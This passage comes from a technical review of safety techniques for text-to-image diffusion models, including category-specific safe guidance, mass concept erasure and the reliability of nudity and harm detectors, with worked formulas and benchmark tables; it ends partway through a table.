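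2. It does the same for the user's prompt p, which gives gₚ = ε(z, p) − ε(z).
3. It calculates the cosine between gₚ and each gᵢ.
4. It selects the category with the largest cosine and runs SLD with only that category's terms.

Suppose gₚ is (3, 4) and the category directions are (1, 1) for sexual content, (1, 0) for violence and (−1, 1) for hate. Their cosines with gₚ are 0.99, 0.60 and 0.14, so SLD steers away from sexual content at this step. The latent changes by the next step, so SLD may then steer away from a different category.

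With SAFREE, the method projects the prompt's embedding out of each category's unsafe space and selects the category that leaves the smallest remainder. This version appears to have two weaknesses. The chosen category stays the same throughout denoising because the prompt's embedding doesn't change. A category with more terms also usually covers more directions, so it tends to leave a smaller remainder whatever the prompt.

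The table gives the harmful rates on four sets of prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5. An image counted as harmful if either NudeNet or Q16 flagged it. In the last two rows, a language model read the prompt and chose one category for SLD before generation. QwenGuard is a model built for safety classification.

| Method | I2P | T2VSafetyBench | Unsafe Diffusion | CoProV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 42.2% | 58.3% | 52.3% | 28.2% |
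| SAFREE | 20.0% | 41.5% | 24.2% | 14.2% |
| SAFREE with CASG | 18.9% | 37.5% | 17.5% | 11.8% |
| SLD | 12.7% | 25.2% | 15.7% | 7.1% |
| SLD with CASG | 10.2% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 3.9% |
| SLD, GPT-4o chooses | 11.6% | 12.3% | 20.1% | – |
| SLD, QwenGuard chooses | 14.0% | 21.1% | 23.3% | – |

CASG improved both safeguards on all four sets, and SLD with CASG had the lowest harmful rate on each. The size of the improvement varied by category. On I2P, CASG reduced SLD's harmful rate for sexual content by 61.2%, to 6.1%, which implies a rate of about 15.7% for SLD alone, but it reduced the rate for harassment by only 1.0%. The benefit also depends partly on the wording of SLD's list, since CASG lowered the harmful rate on T2VSafetyBench by only 4.2 points when the list used synonyms.

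The language models' results show that choosing a single category can help even without updating the choice. On T2VSafetyBench, GPT-4o's choice gave about five sixths of CASG's improvement over SLD, but on Unsafe Diffusion, both language models did worse than SLD with its full list. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the models misclassified ambiguous prompts and couldn't respond to changes during denoising. Another possible reason is that Unsafe Diffusion includes political content, which none of the seven categories clearly covers.

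It is hard to tell how much the updating contributes, because CASG also differs from the language models in comparing noise predictions rather than using the prompt. Testing a version of CASG that kept its first choice throughout would separate the two effects.

The main drawback is slower generation, because every category needs its own noise prediction at every step. On an H100, a high-end graphics processor, SLD took 4.0 seconds per image. Adding CASG raised this to 5.0 seconds for two categories and 10.3 seconds for seven, about one extra second for each added category. CASG added negligible time to SAFREE, because that version only compares embeddings.

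CASG also always selects a harm category, even when the prompt asks for a wooden bench, because one category always has the largest cosine. SLD then steers away from that category unless its own threshold prevents this. On harmless captions, CLIPScore was 29.4 with CASG and 29.2 with SLD alone, compared with 31.4 for the unmodified model. CASG therefore doesn't seem to make harmless images worse than SLD alone does, but it doesn't recover what SLD loses either.

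### Correcting several categories at once

Park and colleagues designed their method, CALM (Counterfactual Adaptive Local Modulation), for prompts that may involve more than one harm. Unlike CASG, it specifies both what to move the prompt away from and what to move it towards. It pairs each of the 30 unsafe terms per category described earlier with a harmless one, such as "noose" with "cord", "beating" with "drumming" and "nudity" with "portrait". The pairing is meant to avoid the damage to harmless meanings that the researchers found when they removed one broad unsafe subspace.

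CALM first decides which categories apply. For a prompt embedding x and a pair with unsafe embedding u and harmless embedding b, it calculates

m = cos(x, u) − cos(x, b)

A positive m means that the prompt is closer to the unsafe term. The method then combines the 30 values for each category into one score:

score = 0.1 · log(average of exp(m / 0.1))

This score lies between the average and the maximum of the values. If one pair has an m of 0.2 and the other 29 have −0.05, the average is about −0.04 and the score is about −0.02, so one close match is not always enough to make the score positive. CALM selects up to three categories with positive scores and leaves the generation unchanged if there are none.

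It next corrects the embeddings of individual words. For each selected category, it averages the differences between the unsafe and harmless embeddings and scales the result to length 1, which gives a direction q. It then moves a word's embedding h the shortest distance that satisfies

q · h_new ≤ −0.05 · ‖h‖

Words that already satisfy this don't change. If q is (1, 0) and h is (3, 4), the new embedding is (−0.25, 4). A simple projection would give (0, 4), so CALM moves the embedding slightly further, to the harmless side of the boundary.

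When several categories apply, the new embedding has to satisfy each category's condition in full, which avoids dilution between categories. Two conditions can both be met when their directions are 120 degrees apart, but not when they are exactly opposite. Some dilution can still occur within a category, because q is an average over 30 pairs that may point in quite different directions.

The last correction applies to the noise predictions in the first 30% of the steps. For each selected category, the method compares the prediction for the unsafe terms with the one for the harmless terms. The difference, scaled to length 1, gives a direction d at each position in the image. If r is the prompt's contribution to the guidance, CALM subtracts

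3w · max(d · r, 0) · d

The weights w add up to 1 across the selected categories, and a cap limits the total correction to the length of r. The weights differ little between strong and weak matches. For example, scores of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02 give weights of 35%, 33% and 32%. CALM therefore subtracts up to three times the unsafe component when one category is selected, but only about one times each component when three are selected.

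On the nudity prompts in Ring-A-Bell, CALM reduced the attack success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 79.7% to 7.6%. CLIPScore on harmless captions fell only slightly, from 31.2 to 30.9, but generation time rose from 5.5 to 7.7 seconds per image. CALM was less effective on Flux, where it reduced the attack success rate from 73.4% to 43.0%.

### What CALM's tests show about conflicts

Park and colleagues also compared CALM with CASG on Ring-A-Bell. CASG lowered the attack success rate for SLD from 64.6% to 48.1%, but raised it for SAFREE from 27.8% to 72.2%. Adversarial wording may have led CASG to select the wrong category, an error that matters more when the choice stays fixed. The two versions of SAFREE may also have used different terms.

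The researchers attribute CALM's advantage to selecting several categories instead of one. This test can't confirm that, because the prompts target nudity and the detector measures only nudity. CALM also differs from CASG in its matched terms and in how it corrects the embeddings. An ablation that removed or changed one part at a time gives a better idea of which parts matter.

| Version | Attack success | CLIPScore |
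|---|---|---|
| Full CALM, up to three categories | 6.7% | 26.8 |
| Up to seven categories | 6.7% | 26.3 |
| No correction of the noise predictions | 10.0% | 27.4 |
| No correction of the word embeddings | 28.9% | 29.9 |
| One projection for all unsafe terms | 45.6% | 31.3 |

Each figure is an average over three trials of 30 prompts. Correcting the word embeddings clearly helps, and the full method is much safer than a single projection for all unsafe terms. But the difference between 6.7% and 10.0% is one prompt in 30, so the benefit of correcting the noise predictions is uncertain.

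Allowing seven categories instead of three did not change the attack success rate. The average nudity score rose from 0.123 to 0.134 and CLIPScore fell by 0.5, both small changes for a test of this size. Park and colleagues take these changes as support for limiting the number of categories. More cautiously, the results suggest that the limit hardly matters on these prompts, perhaps because few of them had positive scores for more than three categories.

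*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) also improves SLD and SAFREE, but without choosing a category. It leaves the list of unsafe concepts unchanged and, at each step, applies a direct correction, a milder one that protects harmless content, or only the original safeguard. The choice depends on how well each possible correction matches the signs of unsafe content in the current prediction and how much it would interfere with the rest of the prompt.

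On prompts from seven harm categories, it reduced the average share of inappropriate images from 17.0% to 13.1% for SLD and from 15.3% to 8.8% for SAFREE, and the share fell in every category. On Ring-A-Bell, SAFREE with this method let through about 2 of 79 attacks, compared with about 6 for CALM in Park and colleagues' test. The difference is small, but it suggests that better control of how and when to apply a list may help as much as dividing it into categories. The main comparison in *Decoupled Safety Control* doesn't include CASG, so it is unclear which approach handles conflicts better.

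### Prompts with two harms or an unlisted one

Suppose a prompt leads to a picture with both nudity and blood. At each step, CASG steers away from only the closest harm category. If the closest category alternates between the two, both harms receive some correction, and SLD's momentum term carries part of each correction into later steps. If nudity is slightly closer at every step, CASG never steers specifically away from blood.

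Xiang and colleagues count a picture as harmful if either detector flags it, so removing only the nudity from a picture with other harms wouldn't normally count as a success. The low harmful rates therefore suggest that CASG handles some mixed prompts. But the results don't separate prompts with one harm from those with two, and choosing a single category should matter most for prompts with two.

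CALM can correct two harms at once. Park and colleagues tested it on 379 I2P prompts, some of which involved several harm categories. Qwen3-VL checked the images for each of seven categories, and the average harm rate fell from 37.8% to 15.9%. CALM also had the lowest average when Gemma 3 judged the images, although SLD combined with SGF came close. These averages treat each category separately, so they don't show how often CALM removed every harm from an image. A direct test would use prompts with two known harms and count the images that contain neither.

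Both methods still need someone to name the categories, and they respond differently to a harm outside the list. CASG steers away from the closest listed category, even if it is irrelevant. The experiments with mismatched categories suggest that if sexual content were missing from SLD's default list, steering away from the best of the three other categories tested would leave 59.4% of the images harmful, compared with 3.2% for the right category. If violence were missing, steering away from illegal activity would leave 18.6% harmful, compared with 6.2% for the right category. Protection against an unlisted harm therefore depends heavily on whether a listed category shares its visual content.

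CALM leaves the picture unchanged if the prompt isn't closer to the unsafe terms in any category. This protects harmless requests, but it can also let an unlisted harm through. Park and colleagues tested CALM on ViSU, a dataset with 20 harm categories, when CALM had terms for only seven. CALM reduced the share of unsafe images from 32.0% to 11.5%, compared with 18.0% for SLD and 20.5% for SAFREE. This is encouraging, but many of the 20 categories probably overlap with the seven. With only 200 images per method, the gap between CALM and SLD could also be due to chance.

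Harmful combinations of harmless concepts are probably harder still. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026) tested 13 text-to-image models on 20,000 prompts built from 51 pairs of concepts that are safe separately but harmful together. Models that followed the prompt more faithfully produced harmful combinations more often. Safety filters, detectors trained for this problem and concept erasure all failed on combinations they hadn't seen. The study didn't test CASG or CALM, but both compare a prompt with lists of unsafe terms, and a prompt made of harmless concepts may not be close to any of those terms.

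A discovered concept could become a new category in either system. CASG would need a text embedding for it, which developers might recover from example pictures, and CALM would also need a matching harmless concept. Nobody seems to have tried this. At one extra second per category, CASG would take nearly two minutes per image with 100 discovered concepts. Grouping related concepts would save time, but each group would again be a joined list, risking the dilution that CASG is meant to avoid.

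## Interference when many concepts are removed from the weights

A discovery system might return hundreds of unsafe concepts, and the developers of an openly released model would want to remove them all from its weights. Each removal also changes how the model responds to other concepts, and these side effects can build up.

Suppose two concepts have the embeddings c₁ = (1, 0) and c₂ = (0.8, 0.6). Projecting out c₁ reduces c₂ to (0, 0.6), which removes 64% of its squared length. For any two vectors, this share is the square of the cosine between them. This is useful if c₂ is also harmful, but it damages the model if c₂ is harmless. Small overlaps add up when many concepts are removed. If a harmless concept has a cosine of 0.1 with each of 50 erased concepts, and those 50 are perpendicular to one another, each removal takes 1% of its original squared length and together they take half.

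In principle, removing one harm could also strengthen another. Let c₃ = (−0.6, 0.8) represent a second harm. A prompt with embedding c₂ has no component along c₃, because the two vectors are perpendicular. After the projection, the remaining (0, 0.6) has a component of 0.48 along c₃, so the prompt now points partly towards that harm. Researchers have measured the damage to harmless concepts in detail, but there is much less evidence on whether erasing one harm strengthens another.

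### From ten erased objects to twenty

MACE (2024) was an early attempt to erase many concepts at once. For each concept, it trains a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a pair of small matrices whose product it adds to one of the model's weight matrices. The training weakens the cross-attention between the concept's words and the parts of the picture that show the concept. MACE then combines the adapters into a single set of weights.

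Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, measured how MACE affects other concepts as the list of erased concepts grows. They left 100 objects and 100 celebrities off the list and generated eight pictures of each. "Domain-specific accuracy" is the share of these pictures in which a classifier recognises the requested object or celebrity, so it measures damage to harmless concepts rather than how well the erasure worked.

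| Erased with MACE | Retained objects recognised | Retained celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 10 objects | 92.87% | 83.87% |
| 20 objects | 79.87% | 81.00% |
| 10 objects and 10 celebrities | 81.25% | 81.62% |
| 20 objects and 20 celebrities | 59.12% | 76.62% |

Before any erasure, accuracy was about 97% for objects and 87% for celebrities. Erasing 20 objects instead of 10 lowered accuracy for the retained objects by 13 percentage points. Erasing 10 celebrities in place of the additional 10 objects lowered it by 11.6 points, although celebrities have little in common with objects such as pineapples or trailer trucks. The number of erased concepts seems to matter almost as much as their similarity to the retained ones.

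Erasing many related concepts also damages the broader concept they belong to. As the list of celebrities grew, pictures of a "person" got worse. Tu and colleagues therefore group related concepts under a parent, such as "jay" and "macaw" under "bird", and train one adapter for each group. The adapter changes the output for an embedding h from Wh to

Wh + ABh

The researchers choose B so that Bh is close to zero for descriptions of the parent, and train only A. The response to "bird" then stays nearly the same whatever A learns.

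With 20 objects and 20 celebrities erased, accuracy on retained objects was 73.88% with this method and 59.12% with MACE. In a test with a longer list, an ordinary adapter scored 56.5%, one with a random, fixed B scored 59.9%, and one with the specially chosen B scored 61.5%. About two thirds of the gain came from training fewer weights, and the rest came from the choice of B.

The method is also harder to apply to harmful concepts, because the natural parent of "stabbing" and "shooting" is "violence", which developers would want to remove as well. For "nudity" and three similar terms, Tu and colleagues used the empty prompt as the parent.

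### How successive edits add up

Discovery would probably continue after a model's release, so developers would have to edit a model they had already edited. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, studied this using methods that calculate new value matrices for the cross-attention layers. Each edit removes one concept by adding a matrix of the form

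Δᵢ = αᵢβᵢᵀ

For a prompt embedding c, the edit changes the output by αᵢ(βᵢ · c). The vector βᵢ determines how strongly the prompt triggers the edit, and αᵢ determines the direction in which the output moves. After N edits, the output for an unrelated prompt has moved by a vector whose squared length is

Σᵢ Σⱼ (βᵢ · c)(αᵢ · αⱼ)(βⱼ · c)

Suppose each of 100 edits moves the output by 0.1. The total shift is 10 if they all move it in the same direction, but only 1 if their directions are perpendicular to each other.

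To find the sources of this interference, Wu and colleagues split the prompt into two parts, c = s·c\* + c⊥. Here c\* is the safe target that all the edits share, such as "person" for celebrities, and c⊥ is perpendicular to it. If aᵢ = βᵢ · c\*, rᵢ = βᵢ · c⊥ and gᵢⱼ = αᵢ · αⱼ, the squared length becomes

s² Σ aᵢaⱼgᵢⱼ + 2s Σ aᵢrⱼgᵢⱼ + Σ rᵢrⱼgᵢⱼ

where each sum covers every pair of edits. The first sum comes from the shared safe target, because a prompt that resembles "person" can trigger every edit a little. The third comes from the rest of the prompt and grows when different edits move the output in overlapping directions. The second combines the two effects.

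Their method, CEASE, adds two constraints to SPEED:

1. No edit may change the response to the safe target, so Δᵢc\* = 0. This makes every aᵢ zero and removes the first two sums.
2. When the method detects interference, it removes from the new edit the main directions in which past edits have moved the output. This reduces gᵢⱼ for different edits. If it were zero for all of them, only N terms would remain instead of N².

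The table shows the results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 after the researchers erased 100 celebrities one at a time.

| Method | Erased celebrities recognised | Retained celebrities recognised | CLIPScore, unrelated captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 88.0% | 70.6% | 26.5 |
| ESD | 23.0% | 12.9% | 22.0 |
| UCE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.2 |
| RECE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.3 |
| SPEED | 0.3% | 54.4% | 22.1 |
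| CEASE | 3.5% | 65.9% | 26.2 |

UCE and RECE score perfectly in the first column only because their images have degenerated into noise or black frames. The first constraint alone raised SPEED's figure for retained celebrities from 54.4% to 65.2%, and adding the second raised it to 65.9%. The shared safe target was apparently the main problem in this test.

The decomposition doesn't fully explain the damage. It showed slightly less interference for UCE than for CEASE on unrelated captions, yet UCE's pictures were far worse. One reason may be that the decomposition covers only the value matrices, whereas UCE also edits the keys. CEASE's protection can also weaken the erasure. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, 34.2% of the erased celebrities were still recognisable with CEASE, compared with 12.2% with SPEED.

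### Editing only the directions that harmless prompts rarely use

HOSE, from Wei and colleagues, protects a broad sample of harmless captions. It puts their embeddings into the columns of a matrix C and calculates the eigenvectors of CCᵀ. An eigenvector with a large eigenvalue is a direction in which the embeddings have large components overall, so HOSE edits the weights only along directions whose eigenvalues are below a threshold.

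The "hierarchical" in the method's full name refers to the layers of the U-Net, not to a hierarchy of concepts. The threshold is 5% of the largest eigenvalue in the early layers, 6% in the middle and 20% in most of the later ones. A higher threshold allows edits along more directions, which removes more of the target but protects everything else less. The early layers have the lowest threshold because an error there passes through more of the network.

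Wei and colleagues used HOSE to remove nudity and violence together. NudeNet's detections on the I2P prompts fell from 560 to 116, and CLIPScore on harmless captions fell from 26.4 to 26.1. Using one threshold for all layers gave 109 detections and a CLIPScore of 26.0, so varying the threshold by layer made little difference. Applying the loosest threshold to every layer reduced detections to 54 but lowered CLIPScore to 25.3.

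Protecting some concepts can increase the damage to others. In the earlier example, suppose c₁ is the concept to erase and c₂ is harmless and protected. The edit can use only the direction perpendicular to c₂, (0.6, −0.8), and c₁ has a component of just 0.6 in that direction. To change the response to c₁ by the full amount, the edit must be 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as strong. The response to a third concept at (0.6, −0.8) would then change by about 1.7 times the amount intended for c₁, compared with 0.6 times if c₂ were not protected.

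Wei and colleagues expect unrelated concepts to overlap only a little, so they think HOSE could remove many at once. They acknowledge that related concepts may interfere with each other, and they did not test HOSE on a long list of concepts.

### Choosing a nearby safe target

*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* examines how far the side effects of erasing a single concept spread. The researchers chose 25 objects in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. They erased one concept at a time, generated 500 pictures of each object and checked whether a classifier's top five predictions for each picture included that object.

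Erasing a concept mostly damaged similar concepts. Erasing "English springer" damaged pictures of other dogs but hardly affected vehicles or buildings. The exceptions were "bell cote" and "oboe", which got worse whichever concept the researchers erased. The original model had depicted these two correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the others, so concepts that a model depicts poorly may be the most easily damaged. If so, Tu and colleagues may have underestimated the damage, because they tested only objects that Stable Diffusion depicts especially well.

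In MACE's results, erasing celebrities harmed the generation of objects, which seems hard to reconcile with side effects being local. The difference may arise because a loss too small to notice after one removal can become large after 20, or because the two studies used different erasure methods.

The damage also depended on the safe target. An unrelated target did about as much damage as the empty prompt, while a synonym did little damage but barely removed the concept. The best choice was a closely related concept, such as "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer".

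The paper's method, Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), searches for such a target automatically. For a concept e, it uses the quantity

‖ε_new(e) − ε(t)‖² + λ‖ε_new(t) − ε(t)‖²

where ε is the original model's noise prediction, ε_new is the edited model's and λ is a weight. AGE alternates between choosing the target t that makes this quantity largest and training the model to make it smaller. The first term favours targets that differ from e, which rules out synonyms. The second favours targets that the edit disturbs, which tend to be close relatives of e. Training then teaches the model to respond to e as it used to respond to t, while keeping its response to t unchanged. The target can be a mixture of several words.

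In one test, the researchers erased five of ten kinds of object. A classifier still recognised the other five in 73.6% of pictures with AGE, 47.4% with MACE and 23.4% with UCE, compared with 78.0% for the original model. For the concept "nudity", AGE tried targets including "model", "drawing" and "toy".

For other harms, a closely related concept may also be harmful. The formula doesn't require t to be safe, and the closest concept to "stabbing" that isn't a synonym might be "shooting". AGE could then replace one harm with another, so a system that automatically erased discovered concepts would have to restrict the words AGE can choose from.

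### A separate expert for each harm category

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AlignGuard*, tried to remove 723 harmful concepts. Lei and colleagues compared their own method with AlignGuard under its earlier name, SafetyDPO. Liu and colleagues found that their training became less effective as they added concepts. They suspected that the task had become too varied, since harm often depends on the whole scene, and that patterns would be easier to learn within one category. They therefore trained seven LoRA "experts", one for each harm category, on pairs of harmful and safe pictures.

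Applying all seven experts at once can cause interference, and running them separately would multiply the generation time. Liu and colleagues merge them into one using a procedure they call Co-Merge:

1. They run 100 unsafe prompts, spread evenly across the categories, through the model with each expert in turn.
2. For each neuron and each prompt, they record which expert produces the largest activation, ignoring its sign.
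3. They copy each neuron from the expert that came first most often.

If the violence expert has the largest activation for 40 prompts, the sexual-content expert for 35 and the others for 25, the merged version uses the violence expert's neuron and discards the other experts' versions of it. This avoids averaging changes that may cancel out, but it relies on different categories mostly using different neurons.

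The expert merged with Co-Merge left 4% to 9% of images harmful, depending on the category. A single LoRA trained on all the categories left 16% to 22%. Averaging the experts' weights left 14% harmful overall, twice as many as Co-Merge. This weaker effect resembles the dilution that occurs in safety guidance. But averaging did less damage to harmless images, whose CLIPScore was 33.4 with averaging and 32.3 with Co-Merge, compared with 33.5 for the original model.

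Older methods failed when used to remove all 723 concepts. CLIPScore on harmless captions fell to 19.0 for ESD and 3.1 for UCE. UCE's harmful rate on AlignGuard's test prompts was 2%, but only because the model could no longer follow prompts. On the I2P prompts, the detectors still flagged 25% of UCE's images, perhaps because they misclassified meaningless images as harmful.

AlignGuard may make it unnecessary to erase every discovered concept individually. On prompts covering 200 concepts absent from its training data, it reduced the harmful rate from 41% to 6%. It did much worse on unseen concepts in Lei and colleagues' test, which used different prompts and a different judge.

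### A soft prompt for each category

*PromptGuard* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the task in a similar way but leaves the model's weights unchanged. It trains a single vector, called a soft prompt, for each of four categories (sexual, violent, political and disturbing content). It then adds all four vectors to the end of the user's prompt as if they were extra words. Anyone running an openly released model can leave these vectors out.

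The researchers train the soft prompts separately because they expect different harms to pull a single vector in conflicting directions. Combining the four soft prompts left 1.5% of images unsafe for sexual prompts and 5.2% for violent ones, compared with 3.5% and 13.5% for the best individual soft prompts. For political prompts, the combination left 12.2% unsafe, compared with 6.0% for the best individual soft prompt. This could be another case of dilution, but the combination may have used a different version of the political soft prompt.

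The researchers then added a fifth soft prompt for self-harm. The share of unsafe images fell from 14.5% to 10.3%, apparently measured only on self-harm prompts. With the new soft prompt alone, 23.5% of images were unsafe, so the original four gave more protection against self-harm than the one trained for it. CLIPScore on harmless captions fell from 26.0 to 25.7.

Using one soft prompt per concept can't scale to hundreds of concepts, because the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 accepts at most 77 tokens, including the user's own words.

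### Whether removing one harm revives another

Liu and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they applied each AlignGuard expert by itself to prompts from all seven categories. The table shows the harmful rates for four of them.

| Expert applied | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts | Self-harm prompts | Hate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 54% | 59% | 49% |
| Sexual | 16% | 25% | 25% | 18% |
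| Violence | 18% | 16% | 19% | 18% |
| Self-harm | 22% | 26% | 25% | 21% |
| Hate | 11% | 19% | 16% | 11% |

The harmful rate fell by nearly half or more in all 49 combinations of expert and category. The hate expert worked better on sexual prompts than the sexual-content expert did. Liu and colleagues suggest that the categories share visual features, such as blood in pictures of violence and self-harm.

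This is good evidence that training on pairs of harmful and safe pictures doesn't cause widespread revival, but weaker evidence about methods such as UCE and SPEED, which redirect particular embeddings without learning what a safe picture looks like. An average can also hide revival in a minority of cases. If, out of 100 pictures, an expert made 30 harmful ones safe and 5 safe ones harmful, the harmful rate would still fall by 25 percentage points.

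The papers on the other methods neither report such a revival nor test for it properly:

- Tu and colleagues count nudity only after erasing celebrities, objects and sexual content together.
- Wu and colleagues erase celebrities, artistic styles, and objects or characters, but no harm categories.
- *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* includes the erasure of "nudity" and "gun", but measures the side effects only on harmless objects.
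- Yuan and colleagues don't report whether their self-harm soft prompt changed the results for the original four categories.
- Wei and colleagues remove nudity and violence together, so their main results can't show whether removing one would strengthen the other.

Later removals could also bring back an already erased concept. When Tu and colleagues used MACE to erase ten celebrities as well as ten objects, recognition of the erased objects rose from 5.0% to 8.75%. With eight pictures of each object, that is a rise from 4 to 7 pictures out of 80, which could easily be chance. In Wu and colleagues' test, nearly all the erased celebrities remained unrecognisable after 100 edits with SPEED or CEASE.

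Researchers could test for revival directly by repeating the 25-object experiment with harms in place of the objects. They would erase one harm at a time, generate pictures from prompts about all the others, and compare each picture with the one the original model makes from the same prompt and starting noise. Counting the pictures that changed from safe to harmful would reveal cases that an average hides.

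## Testing whether the result is safe and still useful

A method can pass the usual tests for the wrong reasons. Developers who claim that theirs finds and removes unsafe concepts without a list need to show that no list slipped in through the training data or the detector. They also need to show that the model still draws what people ask for. None of the work described so far includes a complete test of this kind, but it supplies most of the parts:

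1. Leave one harm category out of everything the method sees, then measure that category.
2. Measure every category after each intervention.
3. Score the images with a detector that played no part in building the method.
4. Check harmless prompts in detail.
5. Fine-tune the model on harmless pictures and measure again.
6. Repeat the test on current models.

### Hiding a category

Suppose the hidden category is self-harm. Developers would have to remove it from the prompt pairs, the example images, the safe phrases, the written policy and the prompts they use to choose settings. A safe phrase such as "no gore" would reveal part of the hidden category, as would an autoencoder trained on the keyword-selected I2P prompts. The generator must still be able to depict self-harm, because otherwise there would be no self-harm concept to discover.

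Training on data similar to the test data can make a method look better than it is. In Park and colleagues' test on ViSU's 20 harm categories, Safe-CLIP, a retrained text encoder, had the lowest share of unsafe images, at 9.0%, compared with 11.5% for CALM. But Safe-CLIP had been trained on another part of ViSU. On Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts, attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time against Safe-CLIP and 7.6% of the time against CALM. The prompts' adversarial wording probably explains some of that reversal.

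To score the hidden category, researchers could compare three harmful rates: r₀ for the unmodified model, r₁ for the method with the category included, and r₂ for the method with it hidden. The share of the protection that survives is

(r₀ − r₂) / (r₀ − r₁)

If the rates are 50%, 10% and 30%, half of the protection survives, which is a score of 0.5. This score resembles the held-out transfer ratio but uses finished pictures instead of embeddings. A method that needs no list should score close to 1 for every category. A method that turned every picture into an empty field would also score close to 1, so the test needs harmless prompts too.

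### Looking for rises elsewhere

Measuring every category after each intervention produces a seven-by-seven table. Matching pictures by prompt and starting noise, as in the revival test suggested earlier, also helps researchers judge whether a rise is due to chance. If u pictures became unsafe and s became safe, but the intervention had no real effect on the overall rate, the difference u − s would typically be no larger than about √(u + s).

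Counting how many pictures became unsafe and how many became safe could settle doubtful cases such as the 5.2-point rise in nudity when SLD steered away from hate. On 500 prompts, that rise is 26 more unsafe pictures. The difference is 3.8 standard errors, strong evidence of a real rise, if 36 pictures became unsafe and 10 became safe, but only 1.5 standard errors if 163 became unsafe and 137 became safe.

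The table has 42 cells in which a method aimed at one category could affect another. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about two would show a rise by luck alone, so researchers should retest any rise with new prompts.

### What zero failures means

The earlier calculation of how many pictures it takes to find a rare harm also gives an upper bound on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. For n independent trials, that bound is about 3/n with 95% confidence. If n = 500, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%, and a service that received a million similar requests a day could produce up to about 6,000 harmful pictures daily.

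Many published tests are smaller than this. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, SAGE let through none of the 124 prompts from SneakyPrompt, an attack that searches for wording to evade safeguards. This result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.4%, even for prompts of this kind.

Users can also run the same prompt several times, which can raise their chance of getting an unsafe picture. In *Haste Makes Waste?*, Ziv and Sharif (2026) erased nudity from a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, then generated five pictures from each of 1,000 explicit prompts. NudeNet flagged 3.2% of the pictures, but 12.3% of the prompts produced at least one flagged picture.

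### What the detectors miss

NudeNet misses harms other than nudity, and Q16 only classifies an image as inappropriate or not. If a method removes blood from a picture but adds nudity, Q16 may flag the picture both before and after, without showing that the type of harm changed. Neither detector checks whether the picture still matches the prompt. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* points out that a low flag rate doesn't establish that the scene is still relevant.

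Studies also run NudeNet with different settings. The minimum confidence score for a detection to count is 0.2 in Ziv and Sharif, 0.6 in *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026), and 0.8 in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance*, which sets it high to reduce false alarms. *Beyond Text Prompts* and *SHIFT* (2026) both count bare feet, armpits and bellies as nudity. *SHIFT* counts a picture as inappropriate if either NudeNet or Q16 flags it, so a picture of a barefoot child on a beach could count as a failure.

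Nudity detectors can both miss nude pictures and flag harmless ones. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) tested a detector on easily recognisable nude pictures, paired with harmless ones, from three collections. The detector missed between 12% and 25% of the nude pictures and flagged less than 1% of the harmless ones. In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that another detector, NudeNet, often flagged censored or non-explicit pictures. NudeNet marked 36 of 118 pictures from erased models as nude, while a judge built on the vision-language model LlavaGuard marked none.

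The two detectors can disagree widely even when no concept has been erased. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scored the same pictures from unmodified FLUX.1-dev with both. NudeNet flagged 67.9% and LlavaGuard flagged 11.5%. False alarms from NudeNet, misses by LlavaGuard and different definitions of nudity could all contribute to the gap.

Safety is hard to test partly because some detectors were trained on photographs. *UnsafeBench* (2024) found that NudeNet and Stable Diffusion's safety checker did worse on generated images than on real ones. The safety checker's F1 score fell from 0.833 to 0.727. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labelled 400 generated images, and the safety checker's output matched their final labels on only 59.0% of them. A classifier from the Unsafe Diffusion project matched on 73.5%, and the Moderation API service on 89.2%.

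Errors matter most when the harmful rate is low. If a detector catches a share c of harmful pictures and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, a true rate p appears as

measured rate = c · p + f · (1 − p)

If a detector catches c = 80% of unsafe pictures and wrongly flags f = 1% of harmless ones, a true unsafe rate of 60% appears as 48.4%, and a true rate of 0.5% appears as 1.4%. In the second case, most of the flagged pictures are harmless. A difference between two methods that score 1.0% and 1.2% may therefore come more from the detector's errors than from the methods.

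The measured size of an improvement can also depend on the detector. Ziv and Sharif's erasure method, DICE, reduced NudeNet's flag rate on the fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 by 90%, from 32.3% to 3.2%. With the safety checker, the rate fell by 35%, from 66.5% to 43.1%. Both detectors still ranked DICE ahead of the four other erasure methods in the comparison, so rankings seem more reliable than the rates.

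Two detectors aren't necessarily independent. Q16 and the safety checker both use CLIP, as do many of the safety methods they score. Adding a vision-language judge from another model family helps. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) uses one as its main measure and includes NudeNet only for comparison with earlier work. But the results still depend on how someone defines unsafe content. Park and colleagues' instructions to Qwen3-VL include lingerie under sexual content and arrests under illegal activity, and count even weak or ambiguous evidence as harmful. People should therefore label a sample of pictures from both the original and the edited model, including some that no detector flagged.

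### Detail lost from harmless pictures

FID and CLIPScore can miss damage to ordinary pictures. Yousaf and colleagues checked for it with TIFA, which breaks each prompt into questions about the picture. For a prompt about three red apples, the questions might be whether there are apples, how many there are and what colour they are. TIFA has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions, which a Qwen model answered from one picture per prompt.

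The table shows their results on Stable Diffusion 1.4. AdvUnlearn, the one method not described earlier, trains the text encoder against adversarial prompts. Lower is better for FID and attack success, and higher is better for the other two.

| Method | TIFA | CLIPScore | FID | Attack success |
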